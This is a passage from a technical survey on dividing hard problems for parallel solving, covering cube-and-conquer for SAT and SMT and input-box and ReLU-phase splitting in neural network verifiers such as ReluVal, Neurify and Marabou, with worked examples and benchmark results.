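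They also found that many formulas should not be divided. On the industrial formulas of the 2009 competition, a plain CDCL solver solved 171 within 900 seconds and the original cube-and-conquer solved 114. So the concurrent solver first runs a five-second test and switches to plain CDCL if lookahead seems to contribute little. Over two competitions, 85 of 592 industrial formulas passed the test, about one in seven, as did 169 of 557 crafted ones, which are mostly combinatorial problems and puzzles. Within an hour, the concurrent method solved 63 of the 85 industrial formulas, a modest gain over the 57 solved by plain CDCL, and 112 of the 169 crafted ones, against 90. On the industrial formulas that the test rejected, plain CDCL solved 274 within 900 seconds and the concurrent method solved 208.

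### The Pythagorean triples proof

The best-known success of cube-and-conquer is in pure mathematics. A Pythagorean triple consists of positive whole numbers with $a^2+b^2=c^2$, such as 3, 4 and 5. Heule, Kullmann and Marek used cube-and-conquer to show that the numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be divided into two parts so that neither part contains a complete triple, but the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. It follows that the set of all positive whole numbers cannot be divided this way either.

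The proof for 7,825 required refuting a formula with 3,745 variables after simplification. A first round of lookahead split it into a million cubes in about 1,000 seconds on one core. The cubes contained between 12 and 49 decisions, depending on how quickly each branch became simple. A balanced tree with 20 levels would have produced about as many cubes, but balanced trees perform poorly on such problems. A second round divided each subproblem again, producing billions of smaller cubes in total. For each subproblem, a single CDCL solver worked through the smaller cubes in turn and reused the clauses it had learned.

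The computation took about two days on 800 cores. Splitting used 21,900 CPU hours, more than the 13,200 used for solving. The total of 35,100 CPU hours is about 44 hours per core, so the cores must rarely have been idle. *Cube-and-Conquer for Satisfiability*, a later chapter by Heule, Kullmann and Biere (2018), claims linear speedups on this problem even with thousands of cores.

The quality of the splits greatly affected the total computation time. Heule, Kullmann and Marek estimated that the computation would take 300,000 CPU hours with the default lookahead settings. Adjusting the settings by hand for this problem reduced that total almost ninefold.

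Solutions can also be very unevenly distributed across cubes. In the satisfiable case, 7,824, only one of the million cubes contained any, so a parallel run could stop early only when a worker reached that cube.

The proof for 7,825 filled almost 200 terabytes. It had to refute each cube and show that the cubes cover all possible assignments. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a formally verified program that checked both parts on a reconstruction of the proof. The program took 12 minutes to confirm the coverage and 2,608 days of computing time to confirm that every cube was unsatisfiable.

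### From Boolean formulas to arithmetic

Cube-and-conquer also applies to SMT solving, which is closer to neural network verification because its formulas can contain inequalities between real numbers. A cube can include a literal such as $x\le3$. Hyvärinen and colleagues used lookahead in 2010 to divide Boolean formulas into dozens of parts for a grid of computers, and by 2015 they were also dividing the search space of SMT problems. *Lookahead in Partitioning SMT* (Hyvärinen, Marescotti and Sharygina, 2021) describes the technique in detail.

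Their solver tries both values of each undecided literal and counts how many other literals each value implies. The score of a literal is the smaller of its two counts. The solver builds a tree of fixed depth $d$, which gives $2^d$ subproblems. If it learns a clause that undoes an earlier decision, it usually starts the tree again, since the new clause may have changed every score.

Hyvärinen and colleagues tested the divisions on problems that took between 100 and 1,000 seconds to solve undivided, and they did not count the time spent dividing them. In the theory of equality with uninterpreted functions, which involves no arithmetic, splitting in two made 10 of 13 problems faster to solve, and the other three became faster with 64 subproblems. In linear real arithmetic, splitting in two helped on only about 60% of 144 problems, and some took up to six times as long. One problem became easier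 only with 1,024 subproblems, and several grew steadily harder as the number of subproblems increased.

Hyvärinen and colleagues suspect that the simplex algorithm can make the cubes produced by lookahead slow to solve. An SMT solver keeps a current set of values for the real variables and favors decisions that agree with them, since a disagreement forces simplex to recompute, which can take very long. Lookahead doesn't use these values when it chooses a literal, so a cube may force the solver into this slow recomputation.

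Wilson and colleagues say that earlier attempts to apply cube-and-conquer to SMT had limited success. They pick literals that the solver has already used, such as its earliest decisions on the current branch, instead of running trial propagations. Two literals that imply each other cannot both be decisions on the same branch, so these choices are more likely to be independent and to give subproblems of similar difficulty. They also use scattering, which divides a problem into subproblems with the constraints $C_1$, $\lnot C_1\land C_2$, $\lnot C_1\land\lnot C_2\land C_3$ and so on, with the last one negating every earlier cube. The solver can thus choose each cube based on what happened with the previous ones. Their best results came from portfolios that contained both whole and divided problems.

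### How well the analogy holds for neural networks

The phase of a ReLU neuron corresponds closely to a literal, so a conjunction of phases is a kind of cube. *Cubing for Tuning* (Wu, Barrett and Narodytska, 2025) applies cube-and-conquer to both Boolean formulas and neural network queries, tuning the solver's settings on some of the cubes before solving the rest.

A cube that fixes every ReLU phase can still leave a linear program to solve, whereas setting every variable in a Boolean formula makes each clause true or false. In the earlier example, the query is whether $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ can reach 3.5, and the two neurons give four cubes. If at least one neuron is inactive, interval bounds give $y\le2$, which settles the subquery. If both are active, interval bounds allow each neuron to output 2, so they only give $y\le4$. The solver then needs a linear program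 to show that $y=2x_1$ and so cannot exceed 2.

Lookahead is also much slower for networks. Reluplex's totals for ACAS Xu property 1 imply roughly a quarter of a second per split, while the first million cubes of the triples problem took about a thousandth of a second each, including the lookahead. At a quarter of a second per trial, choosing one neuron to split by testing both phases of 300 neurons would take two and a half minutes. Bound propagation alone would be faster but would give less information about how hard the subqueries are. Wu and colleagues instead rank neurons by polarity, which is quick to compute because it needs only each neuron's bounds, and use trial solving only in an optional preprocessing step called iterative propagation.

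The conquer phase differs even more. Much of the benefit in Boolean solving comes from giving the cubes to a solver that learns clauses. The base solver in Wu and colleagues' 2020 work does not learn clauses from conflicts, so there is no reason to expect the large single-core savings seen on the van der Waerden problems. However, separate workers lose less by not communicating, because they have no learned clauses to share.

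The arithmetic results for SMT are also a reason for caution here, since Reluplex too relies on simplex between its case splits. Wu and colleagues found that some subqueries were slower to solve than the original query, and bad interactions between a forced phase and the current values might explain some of these cases.

Continuous inputs have no real counterpart in Boolean formulas. A lookahead solver can list every literal it might branch on, and a branch must end once all the variables have values. An input between $-1$ and $1$, however, can be split at any point, and the resulting intervals can be split again indefinitely. A solver must therefore choose candidate split points before it can compare them. If it considers only midpoints, the comparison takes little computation on a network with few inputs. ACAS Xu has five inputs, so looking ahead at every midpoint split takes ten trial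 propagations, compared with 600 for the phases of its 300 neurons.

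## Dividing the input region into boxes

Bisection cuts the range of one input in half and leaves the other ranges unchanged. Bisecting input $i$ of the box $[l_1,u_1]\times\dots\times[l_d,u_d]$ produces two boxes, one with the range $[l_i,m]$ for that input and the other with $[m,u_i]$, where $m=(l_i+u_i)/2$. The two boxes cover the original and share only the face where input $i$ equals $m$. A solver can bisect each box again, on the same input or on another.

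### How a smaller box helps

Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) prove in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* that interval bounds never get looser when the box shrinks. The bounds usually get tighter, and the output bound may become tight enough to settle the subquery. A neuron's range may also stop straddling zero, which fixes its ReLU as active or inactive.

The running example shows both effects. The query is whether $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ can reach 3.5 when both inputs are between $-1$ and $1$. The sums that enter the two neurons are $z_1$ and $z_2$.

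| Box | Range of $z_1$ | Range of $z_2$ | Interval bound on $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole region | $[-2,2]$ | $[-2,2]$ | 4 |
| $x_2\ge0$ | $[-1,2]$ | $[-2,1]$ | 3 |
| $x_2\le0$ | $[-2,1]$ | $[-1,2]$ | 3 |
| $x_1\le0$ | $[-2,1]$ | $[-2,1]$ | 2 |
| $x_1\ge0$ | $[-1,2]$ | $[-1,2]$ | 4 |
| $x_1\ge0,\ x_2\ge0$ | $[0,2]$ | $[-1,1]$ | 3 |
| $x_1\ge0,\ x_2\le0$ | $[-1,1]$ | $[0,2]$ | 3 |

As before, two boxes are enough if the solver cuts $x_2$ at 0, even though neither box fixes a ReLU. If the solver cuts $x_1$ first, it must also cut the right half on $x_2$, so the proof takes three boxes, although both inputs start with ranges of the same width. The second cut also fixes a ReLU in each of the two quarters it creates. For example, $z_1$ is never negative where both inputs are at least 0, so the first ReLU is active there.

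Cutting only $x_1$ would never settle the query, because one box always contains $x_1=1$ and the full range of $x_2$, no matter how thin the boxes are. Interval arithmetic still gives $y\le4$ on that box.

If every input is cut often enough, the bounds do converge. Wang and colleagues show that dividing each range into $N$ equal parts limits the excess width of the output interval to

$$\frac{2L\cdot w(X)}{N},$$

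where $w(X)$ is the width of the original box and $L$ is a constant such that the output interval is never more than $L$ times as wide as the box. Doubling $N$ therefore halves the limit. This is enough to prove any property that holds with some margin, such as the margin of 1.5 between the true maximum of 2 and the threshold of 3.5. With no margin, the cutting may go on forever.

### Choosing which input to cut

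The simplest rule is to cut the widest input range. It takes almost no computation, and every range keeps shrinking. However, the widths depend on the units. A distance may run from 400 to 10,000 while an angle in radians spans at most about 6.3, so a solver must scale the ranges before comparing them. The rule also ignores how the network uses each input. In the running example, the widths are tied, so the rule can't determine which range to cut.

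The 2019 version of Marabou used a rule that runs the network on many sample inputs before choosing a split. Wu and colleagues note that this sampling adds considerable overhead. They found that both rules perform reasonably well on networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu, so the sampling seems to have helped little there.

ReluVal, the verifier that Wang and colleagues built, estimates how strongly each input can influence the output. It works backwards from the output through the weights and computes a range for the derivative with respect to each input. An active ReLU multiplies the derivative by 1, an inactive one by 0, and an unfixed one by anything in $[0,1]$. The influence of input $x_j$ on box $X$ is then

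$$S_j(X)=\max_{x\in X}\left|\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_j}\right|\cdot w(X_j),$$

with the derivative's computed range supplying an upper estimate of the maximum. ReluVal cuts the input with the largest value. Changing the units makes no difference here, because a wider range comes with a proportionally smaller derivative.

In the running example, this rule selects $x_1$, which is the worse choice. Both ReLUs are unfixed, so the derivative lies in $[0,1]+[0,1]=[0,2]$ for $x_1$ and in $[0,1]-[0,1]=[-1,1]$ for $x_2$. Multiplying the largest absolute derivative by the width of 2 gives influences of 4 and 2. The output does respond more to $x_1$, but the interval bound is loose because $x_2$ pushes the two neurons in opposite directions. Interval arithmetic loses that connection, and only a cut on $x_2$ restores part of it.

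ReluVal has a second check that handles the example. If the derivative with respect to an input never changes sign on the box, the output is monotone in that input, so the output's extremes occur at the two ends of the input's range. ReluVal then tests those two values instead of cutting the range. Here $y$ never falls as $x_1$ rises, so $y$ is largest at $x_1=1$. At that value both neurons are active for every $x_2$, and $y=(1+x_2)+(1-x_2)=2$.

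A solver can also try each cut and compare the results. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, choose the input whose bisection most improves the output bound, as estimated with a fast bounding method. On the running example, the worse half has a bound of 3 after a cut on $x_2$ and 4 after a cut on $x_1$, so this rule picks $x_2$. This one-step lookahead needs two trial propagations per input variable, which makes ten for ACAS Xu and 1,568 for an MNIST image.

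*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) combines two of these ideas. One of its rules splits the input with the largest estimated improvement, except on every $k$-th split, when it cuts the widest range. These exceptions keep the solver from repeatedly skipping over an input that helps only after several cuts.

### How ReluVal and Neurify check boxes

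ReluVal does not use simplex. It handles each box as follows:

1. It computes bounds on the output.
2. If these prove the property, it closes the box.
3. Otherwise it runs the network on a sample point, by default the midpoint of the box. If the output violates the property, the query is SAT.
4. If the point is harmless, it bisects the box and repeats the process on both halves, up to a preset limit.

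The bounds are symbolic intervals. Each neuron's lower and upper bounds are linear expressions in the inputs rather than numbers, so opposite effects of the same input can cancel. Wang and colleagues give the example of a small network with one input between 4 and 6 and another between 1 and 5, where the output must not exceed 20. Ordinary interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 22. Splitting the second input's range at 3 lowers the bound to 20, which is just enough to prove the property. Symbolic intervals reduce the output to the expression $x_1+2x_2$, whose maximum is 16, and so prove the property without any splitting.

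That example works well because both ReLUs are active throughout the box. When a ReLU is unfixed, ReluVal generally has to replace its expression with numeric bounds. On the whole region of the running example, it replaces both neurons with $[0,2]$ and gets $y\le4$, which is no better than plain interval arithmetic.

The same group's next verifier, Neurify, keeps an expression even for an unfixed ReLU. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, enclose a ReLU with input range $[l,u]$ between two parallel lines:

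$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,z\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\;\le\;\frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l).$$

The upper line is the one that DeepPoly uses, so Neurify's bounds also settle the running example without any cut.

ReluVal and Neurify both check boxes in parallel. Some parts of the region need many more cuts than others, so in ReluVal a few threads often kept working on deep branches while the rest were idle. Starting a new thread for every box would have added too much scheduling overhead, since the depth of a branch can't be known in advance. Instead, ReluVal looks for branches that are likely to be deep and redistributes them among the threads. Neurify keeps a fixed pool of threads with a queue for each and rebalances the queues periodically. According to Wu and colleagues, Neurify cuts the input region on ACAS Xu, while on other networks it splits on neurons and calls a linear solver.

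### The published ACAS Xu results

The two papers used the ten properties from the Reluplex paper and added five more. The table gives the total time in seconds for each property over all the networks tested.

| Property | Reluplex | ReluVal | Neurify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | more than 443,561 | 14,603 | 459 |
| 2 | 123,420 | 117,243 | 16,492 |
| 3 | 35,040 | 19,019 | 601 |
| 4 | 13,920 | 442 | 55 |
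| 6 | 220,331 | 47 | 1.5 |
| All 15 | more than 1,513,000 | about 177,800 | about 19,300 |

In their abstract, Wang and colleagues describe ReluVal as 200 times faster than Reluplex on average, and later in the paper as "up to" 200 times faster on average. The speedup on a single property ranges from 1 on property 2 to 24,580 on one of the added properties, which ReluVal proved in a tenth of a second. Reluplex's total time is only about 8.5 times ReluVal's, though the ratio would be higher if Reluplex had run to completion on the properties where it timed out. Property 2 accounts for two thirds of ReluVal's total time. The figure of 200 is therefore a poor guide to how long a new query would take.

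The abstract also mentions a property that ReluVal proved within four hours on one machine after Reluplex had run for more than five days without a conclusion. These times match the totals for property 1 across 45 networks, so they should not be read as times for a single query.

Another experiment tested the property that the network should advise a strong right turn. It fixed the two angles and two speeds, varied the distance to the intruder from 400 to 10,000, and divided that range into 262,144 sub-intervals. ReluVal found no violations for distances up to about 6,402 and violations throughout the rest of the range.

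The number of sub-intervals is a poor measure of how hard the property was to check. It equals $2^{18}$, the result of 18 rounds of halving. About 62.5% of the sub-intervals were free of violations, and these cover 62.5% of the range, so the sub-intervals must be almost all the same size. ReluVal seems to have cut the entire range down to the chosen precision, because the aim was to map where violations occur. A plain yes-or-no query would probably have ended in the second round, when ReluVal tested 7,600, the midpoint of the right half.

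### Better bounds or more processors

Reluplex runs on one core, whereas ReluVal used several. Wang and colleagues report 8 in the abstract and 16 in the description of the setup. Even perfect use of 16 cores would explain only a 16-fold speedup, so most of the gain on properties where ReluVal was hundreds or thousands of times faster must come from something else. On property 2, the two tools finished in nearly the same time, so ReluVal may have used far more total computing time. The paper has no single-core run of ReluVal, so the exact share of the speedup due to parallelism is unknown.

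In its tests of individual techniques, improving the bounds saved the most time. Symbolic intervals cut the running time by 99.99% compared with plain interval arithmetic, a factor of about 10,000. Choosing which input to split by its influence, instead of taking the inputs in a fixed order, cut the running time by up to 96%. That is a factor of about 25, more than the 16-fold speedup that 16 cores could give at best. The monotonicity check saved about 17%.

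The influence rule achieved this while reducing the tree's average depth by only about 11%. A small change in depth matters because the number of boxes can double with each level. In a full tree of 40 levels, removing four levels leaves one sixteenth of the boxes.

The comparison between ReluVal and Neurify is more informative about bounds because both tools run in parallel. Neurify ran on 8 cores, so extra hardware is unlikely to explain why it needed only about a ninth of ReluVal's total time. However, Wang and colleagues reused ReluVal's times from the earlier paper, so the machines may have differed.

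One test isolated the effect of the bounds, using three MNIST networks, 100 images and a limit of 600 seconds per query. ReluVal settled 15% more cases on average when it used Neurify's bounds but still split the input. Splitting on neurons instead of inputs then settled up to 65% more, so on images the choice of what to split mattered more than the better bounds.

### Why many inputs are a problem

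Bisecting each of the $d$ inputs once turns one box into $2^d$ boxes, which is 32 for the five inputs of ACAS Xu and about $10^{236}$ for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. The number of boxes in the convergence result also grows exponentially with $d$, since dividing each input's range into $N$ parts produces $N^d$ boxes. Halving the limit on the error doubles $N$ and therefore multiplies the number of boxes by $2^d$.

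A solver does not have to cut every input, so these numbers are not a forecast for a particular query. But cutting only a few achieves very little when there are hundreds. Consider a neuron in the first layer whose weighted sum is $\sum_i a_ix_i$, and suppose each input has a range of width $r$. The sum then has a range of width $r\sum_i|a_i|$. Bisecting input $j$ reduces this by the fraction

$$\frac{|a_j|}{2\sum_i|a_i|}.$$

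If all the weights have the same size, the fraction is $1/(2d)$. It is 25% for the two inputs of the running example, where one cut shrinks the width of the range of $z_1$ from 4 to 3. It is 10% for five inputs and about 0.06% for 784. Cutting one pixel's range therefore fixes a first-layer ReLU only if one end of the ReLU's input range was very close to zero. Each new box is almost as hard to verify as the original, and the solver has to verify both.

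Unequal weights make some pixels more useful to split than others, and the influence rule is meant to find them. But splitting even a pixel that contributes ten times the average would narrow the neuron's range by less than 1%.

The experimental results are consistent with this arithmetic. Wang and colleagues tested ReluVal on 1,000 MNIST images, using a network with 1,024 ReLUs. It proved 956 images safe when each pixel could change by at most 1, and 721 when the limit was 2. At higher limits, the share fell quickly towards zero, partly because some images had real violations and partly because more runs timed out. On the MNIST networks in the Neurify paper, ReluVal always timed out once the limit reached 5. Wu and colleagues later found that input splitting solved fewer queries on image networks than sequential Marabou did.

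Researchers have largely concluded that input splitting is best suited to small problems. Bunel and colleagues found that rules for splitting inputs do well on small problems but are either slow to compute with many inputs or ineffective on convolutional networks. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes input splitting as intractable for image classifiers. The verifier NeuralSAT normally splits on neurons but switches to input splitting for small problems such as ACAS Xu, as Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer explain in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023). Some current verifiers bound many boxes at once on a GPU, which makes each box faster to check, but the number of boxes still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

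### When a query with many inputs can still be cut

The number of boxes depends on how many inputs vary, not on the network's architecture. If a query fixes 780 pixels of an image and lets four change, the region has four dimensions, and bisecting each range once gives 16 boxes. The experiment with 262,144 sub-intervals was feasible because few inputs varied. Halving the range of each of the five inputs 18 times would have produced $2^{90}$ boxes.

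Many inputs may also vary together. If a change in brightness adds the same amount $t$ to every pixel, the image $x_i=a_i+t$ depends only on $t$. A verifier can add this equation before the network as a linear layer and split only the range of $t$. Wang and colleagues do something similar in Neurify by bisecting all the pixels at once. They tested a self-driving car network with 30,000 inputs and more than 10,000 ReLUs on ten images, checking whether the steering angle could change by 30 degrees or more. For brightness changes of up to 10, Neurify proved all ten images safe. For changes of up to 70, it proved three safe, found violations for three and timed out on four. When each pixel could change independently by up to 10, it found violations for all ten.

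Splitting the ranges of all pixels together covers every allowed image only if the pixels change uniformly. One piece contains the images in which no pixel gets darker, and the other contains those in which no pixel gets brighter. If pixels can change independently, an image with one brighter and one darker pixel belongs to neither piece, so neither subquery would check it.

In some problems the solver can split a small set of intermediate values instead of the inputs. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) verifies systems that a neural network controls over many time steps. The inputs are the starting state and a disturbance for every step, so their number grows with the length of the run. If the state and each disturbance have five coordinates, a run of 20 steps has 105 inputs. The algorithm can also split one coordinate of the state at a later step, requiring it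 to be at most some value in one subquery and at least that value in the other. This tightens the bounds on the system's motion from that step on, and there are only five coordinates to choose from at each step.

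## Dividing by the phases of ReLU neurons

Instead of cutting an input range, a solver can divide a query at a neuron inside the network. It takes an unfixed ReLU with input $z$ and output $h$ and creates one subquery for each phase:

$$\text{inactive:}\quad z\le0,\ \ h=0\qquad\qquad\text{active:}\quad z\ge0,\ \ h=z.$$

Reluplex adds the same constraints in a case split, but here each case can go to a separate worker. The two phases cover every value of $z$, so the subqueries together cover the whole original query. By default, Marabou 2.0 cuts input ranges only if the network has at most ten inputs, as Wu and colleagues explain in their paper on the tool.

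### The regions that phases create

The running example asks whether $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ can reach 3.5 when both inputs are between $-1$ and $1$. Suppose the solver splits on $h_1$ first. Interval bounds close the inactive case but not the active one, so the solver splits the active case again, this time on $h_2$. Three subqueries are enough:

| Subquery | Inputs it covers | Output there | Maximum of $y$ |
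|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ inactive | $x_1+x_2\le0$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ | 2 |
| $h_1$ active, $h_2$ inactive | $x_2\ge\lvert x_1\rvert$ | $x_1+x_2$ | 2 |
| Both active | $x_1\ge\lvert x_2\rvert$ | $2x_1$ | 2 |

As before, only the case with both neurons active needs a linear program.

Each subquery covers a triangle. The one with $h_1$ inactive takes up half of the square, and the other two a quarter each. Input bounds describe a box with sides parallel to the axes, but the boundary $z=0$ can run in any direction. The smallest box around the largest triangle is the whole original square, so a solver that recorded only input bounds would lose the effect of the split. The solver therefore has to keep $z_1\le0$ as a separate constraint.

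In deeper layers the boundary also bends, because $z$ depends on earlier ReLUs. Suppose another neuron receives $y-1$ as its input. It is active at $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, where $y=1$, but not at the origin halfway between them, where $y=0$. Its active region is therefore not convex, and no set of linear constraints on the inputs alone can describe it. Once the solver also fixes $h_1$ and $h_2$, each piece is a polygon again.

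Fixing every phase divides the input space into convex polyhedra, and the network is affine on each. *Hyperlyve* (2026) presents a verifier that enumerates these polyhedra in parallel, and notes that they form a tree because each region of one layer lies inside a single region of the previous layer. Counting the polyhedra is #P-complete even for a network with one hidden layer, so a solver has no known efficient way to compute in advance how many subqueries a full division by phases would produce.

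On the running example, splitting by phase does slightly worse than splitting the input region into boxes, since cutting $x_2$ at 0 took only two subqueries. Splitting by phase is better when there are many inputs and halving one input's range rarely fixes a ReLU. It fixes at least one ReLU in each subquery however many inputs there are, and its constraint on $z$ limits all the inputs together.

### Balance

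A split is balanced if its subqueries take similar times to solve. Wu and colleagues give the example of two candidate ReLUs. Splitting on one creates subqueries that take 10 and 300 seconds, and splitting on the other creates subqueries that take 150 and 160 seconds. A single worker needs 310 seconds either way. With two workers, the unbalanced split takes 300 seconds and the balanced one takes 160.

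Wu and colleagues want a split to have a low total solving time as well as good balance. For example, two subqueries of 400 seconds each are perfectly balanced, but they take longer than the split into 10 and 300 seconds on any number of processors. The solver cannot measure the total time or the balance until it has solved the subqueries, so it needs an estimate that it can compute very quickly.

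### Polarity

Wu and colleagues estimate balance from the range of the neuron's input. If bound propagation gives $a\le z\le b$ with $a<0<b$, the polarity of the ReLU is

$$p=\frac{a+b}{b-a}.$$

The polarity $p$ lies between $-1$ and $1$ and is 0 when the range is symmetric around zero. It is $8/10=0.8$ for the range $[-1,9]$ and $1/9\approx0.11$ for $[-4,5]$. The fraction of the range above zero is $(1+p)/2$, so the active phase covers 90% of $[-1,9]$ but only about 56% of $[-4,5]$. Splitting on the neuron with range $[-1,9]$ would probably create one easy subquery and one nearly as hard as the original query.

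The rule is to take the first 5% of the unfixed ReLUs, counting from the layer nearest the inputs, and split on the one whose polarity is closest to 0. If none of the 300 ReLUs in an ACAS Xu network is fixed yet, the first 5% is 15 neurons, all in the first hidden layer. Early neurons affect more of the network, so after one is fixed, bound propagation can tighten the bounds of more neurons. The 5% figure came from tuning on a small subset of the benchmarks.

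### Does a symmetric range mean equal difficulty?

The running example shows that a polarity of 0 does not guarantee equally hard subqueries. The input of $h_1$ ranges over $[-2,2]$, so its polarity is 0, and the two phases cover equal halves of the square. Interval bounds resolve the inactive subquery immediately, but the active one needs another split and a linear program.

Part of the reason is that the phases of a ReLU are not symmetric. An inactive ReLU outputs exactly zero, so the inactive phase gives later layers tighter bounds than the active phase does, even when the neuron's input range $[a,b]$ has $a=-b$. Wu and colleagues explain polarity by comparing the range $[0,b]$ in the active phase with $[a,0]$ in the inactive phase. They describe both as ranges of the neuron's output, but $[a,0]$ is the range of its input.

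Polarity also does not depend on the property being verified. Both neurons in the example add to $y$, and the query asks for a large $y$, so fixing either one in its inactive phase immediately rules out a solution. If the neuron lowered the output instead, the active phase might be easier to solve.

Loose bounds can make the rule's choice of neuron even worse. Suppose a neuron in the next layer receives $y-2$. Interval bounds put $y$ in $[0,4]$, so this neuron's input appears to lie in $[-2,2]$ and its polarity is 0. But $y$ never exceeds 2, so the input is never positive. Splitting on this neuron would create an inactive subquery that covers the whole original region and an active one that covers only its right-hand edge. Preferring early neurons helps somewhat, because interval bounds are exact in the first layer when the input region is a box.

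Wu and colleagues did not compare polarity with any other rule for choosing which ReLU to split on, so their experiments cannot show how well it predicts balance. Another approach is to test the candidates before choosing. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, simulate both phases of a candidate, run bound propagation and count how many other ReLUs become fixed. If $a$ of them become fixed in one branch and $b$ in the other, the score is

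$$\frac{ab}{a+b+1}.$$

A split that fixes nine neurons in one branch and one in the other scores about 0.8, while a split that fixes five in each scores about 2.3. In Marabou, Davis and colleagues use polarity only to narrow the choice to ten candidates. They aim to pick the neurons whose phase is most undecided, although the paper's formula gives the highest scores to ranges that lie mostly on one side of zero. They then simulate two levels of splits for each candidate, but only in the top five levels of the search tree, where a bad choice adds the most work.

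They compared this method with two existing rules. BaBSR, from Bunel and colleagues, estimates how much fixing each ReLU would improve the output bound. Pseudo-impact, from *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (2022), keeps a running average of how much each ReLU has changed the total constraint violation during the search. Pseudo-impact has little data at first, so it follows a fixed order near the top of the tree.

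On 235 queries whose input regions come from patterns of neuron activity, adding lookahead to BaBSR raised the number solved from 30 to 47. On 120 queries about networks used in computer systems, adding it to pseudo-impact raised the number solved from 82 to 94, but BaBSR solved 80 with or without it. On 2,000 MNIST queries, the gain was between 1% and 2% with either rule. The lookahead simulations take time, and one easy query went from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds. The time for one hard query fell from 538 to 66 seconds, including 7 seconds of lookahead.

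These results show that measuring the effects of a split is sometimes worth the time, particularly on hard queries. Davis and colleagues did not include the polarity rule in the comparison, so the results do not show how often that rule leads to a bad split. The number of fixed neurons is only an estimate of difficulty. In the running example, neither phase of $h_1$ fixes $h_2$, so the score would be 0 even though the split closes half of the region.

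### Iterative propagation

Some ReLUs have no balanced split. Wu and colleagues try to remove these before dividing the query, using a preprocessing step called iterative propagation:

1. Take an unfixed ReLU and temporarily fix it to the phase with the smaller part of its range, which is probably the easier one.
2. Run the base solver on the resulting query for a short time, by default two seconds.
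3. If the answer is UNSAT, fix the ReLU permanently to the other phase. If time runs out, leave it unfixed.
4. Do the same for the remaining unfixed ReLUs.
5. If any ReLU became fixed during the pass, start another pass, because the new constraints may make other trials succeed.

Step 3 is sound because an UNSAT answer means any solution must lie in the other phase. Lookahead solvers for Boolean formulas use the same principle but run only unit propagation, whereas iterative propagation runs the complete verifier.

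This is enough to solve the running example without dividing it. The solver first tries $h_1$ inactive, gets UNSAT and fixes $h_1$ as active. It then does the same with $h_2$. Both neurons are now active, so the whole query is linear, and the solver finds that $y=2x_1$ cannot reach 3.5.

The step works best on ReLUs whose polarity is far from zero. A ReLU with the input range $[-1,9]$ is a poor choice for a split, but its inactive phase covers only a small part of that range and may be quick to refute. Removing such ReLUs also makes the next split more likely to be balanced.

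Iterative propagation can be slow. With 300 unfixed ReLUs, one pass takes up to 600 seconds of computing time, or 75 seconds if the trials, which are independent, run in parallel on eight cores. On the 42 UNSAT queries for ACAS Xu property 4, which are fairly easy, adding iterative propagation raised the total time from 1,468 to 3,404 seconds, or about 46 extra seconds per query. Over all the benchmarks, Marabou with this step was behind at first but overtook the version without it after about 500 seconds.

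Wu and colleagues then varied the time limit for each trial. They ran 40 queries each from ACAS Xu, TinyTaxiNet and MNIST on 32 cores, with an hour per query. Longer trials fixed more ReLUs and made the main search faster. But beyond eight seconds per ReLU, the extra preprocessing time cancelled the gain.

The best limit probably depends on the hardware. Running 300 eight-second trials takes at most 75 seconds on 32 cores but could take five minutes on eight. The comparison included only queries that every setting solved within the hour, which excluded any query that needed long trials to finish. The experiment may therefore underestimate the value of longer trials on the hardest queries.

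### Which phase to try first

The order in which a solver tries the two phases usually makes little difference on an UNSAT query, but on a SAT query, trying a phase that contains a solution first may avoid most of the search. Wu and colleagues use polarity to choose the order too, which they call a direction heuristic. The solver tries the active phase first if the polarity is positive and the inactive phase first if it is negative. They reason that the wider part of the range is more likely to contain a solution.

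The solver uses the same rule to choose repairs. Suppose a ReLU's input has the range $[-2,1]$, and simplex gives it an input of $-1$ and an output of 1. The solver can repair this by lowering the output to 0 or raising the input to 1. The polarity is $-1/3$, so the solver lowers the output, which matches the inactive phase.

The direction heuristic is least informative at the splits that the polarity rule ranks highest. A ReLU with the range $[-4,5]$ is a good one to divide on because neither phase is much wider than the other. The order in which subqueries start also does not matter if there are enough workers to run them all at once. Most of the heuristic's benefit therefore probably comes from inside the base solver, which repairs and splits on ReLUs with all kinds of ranges. This would fit the results, since the heuristic slightly increased the number of UNSAT queries solved as well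 as SAT ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that different repairs change which ReLUs the solver later splits on.

### Sign activations in binarized networks

Phase splits also work for other activation functions made of linear pieces. A binarized network stores many of its weights as single bits and uses the sign function, which outputs $-1$ for a negative input and $1$ otherwise. Amir, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks*, added this function to Marabou. For a neuron with input $b$ and output $f$, the two subqueries are:

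$$\text{negative:}\quad b<0,\ \ f=-1\qquad\qquad\text{positive:}\quad b\ge0,\ \ f=1.$$

The phases of a ReLU can safely overlap at zero, but the sign function jumps from $-1$ to $1$ there, so writing $b\le0$ for the negative phase would allow the wrong output at $b=0$ and might produce a false counterexample. Inside the solver, Amir and colleagues instead use $b\le-\epsilon$ for a small positive $\epsilon$. This leaves out values of $b$ between $-\epsilon$ and $0$, and they claim soundness and completeness only if $\epsilon$ is small enough.

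They compute polarity with the same formula and choose the most balanced neuron among the first five candidates. Their premise is somewhat more likely to hold here than for ReLUs, because both phases make the output constant, so neither passes a wide range to later layers.

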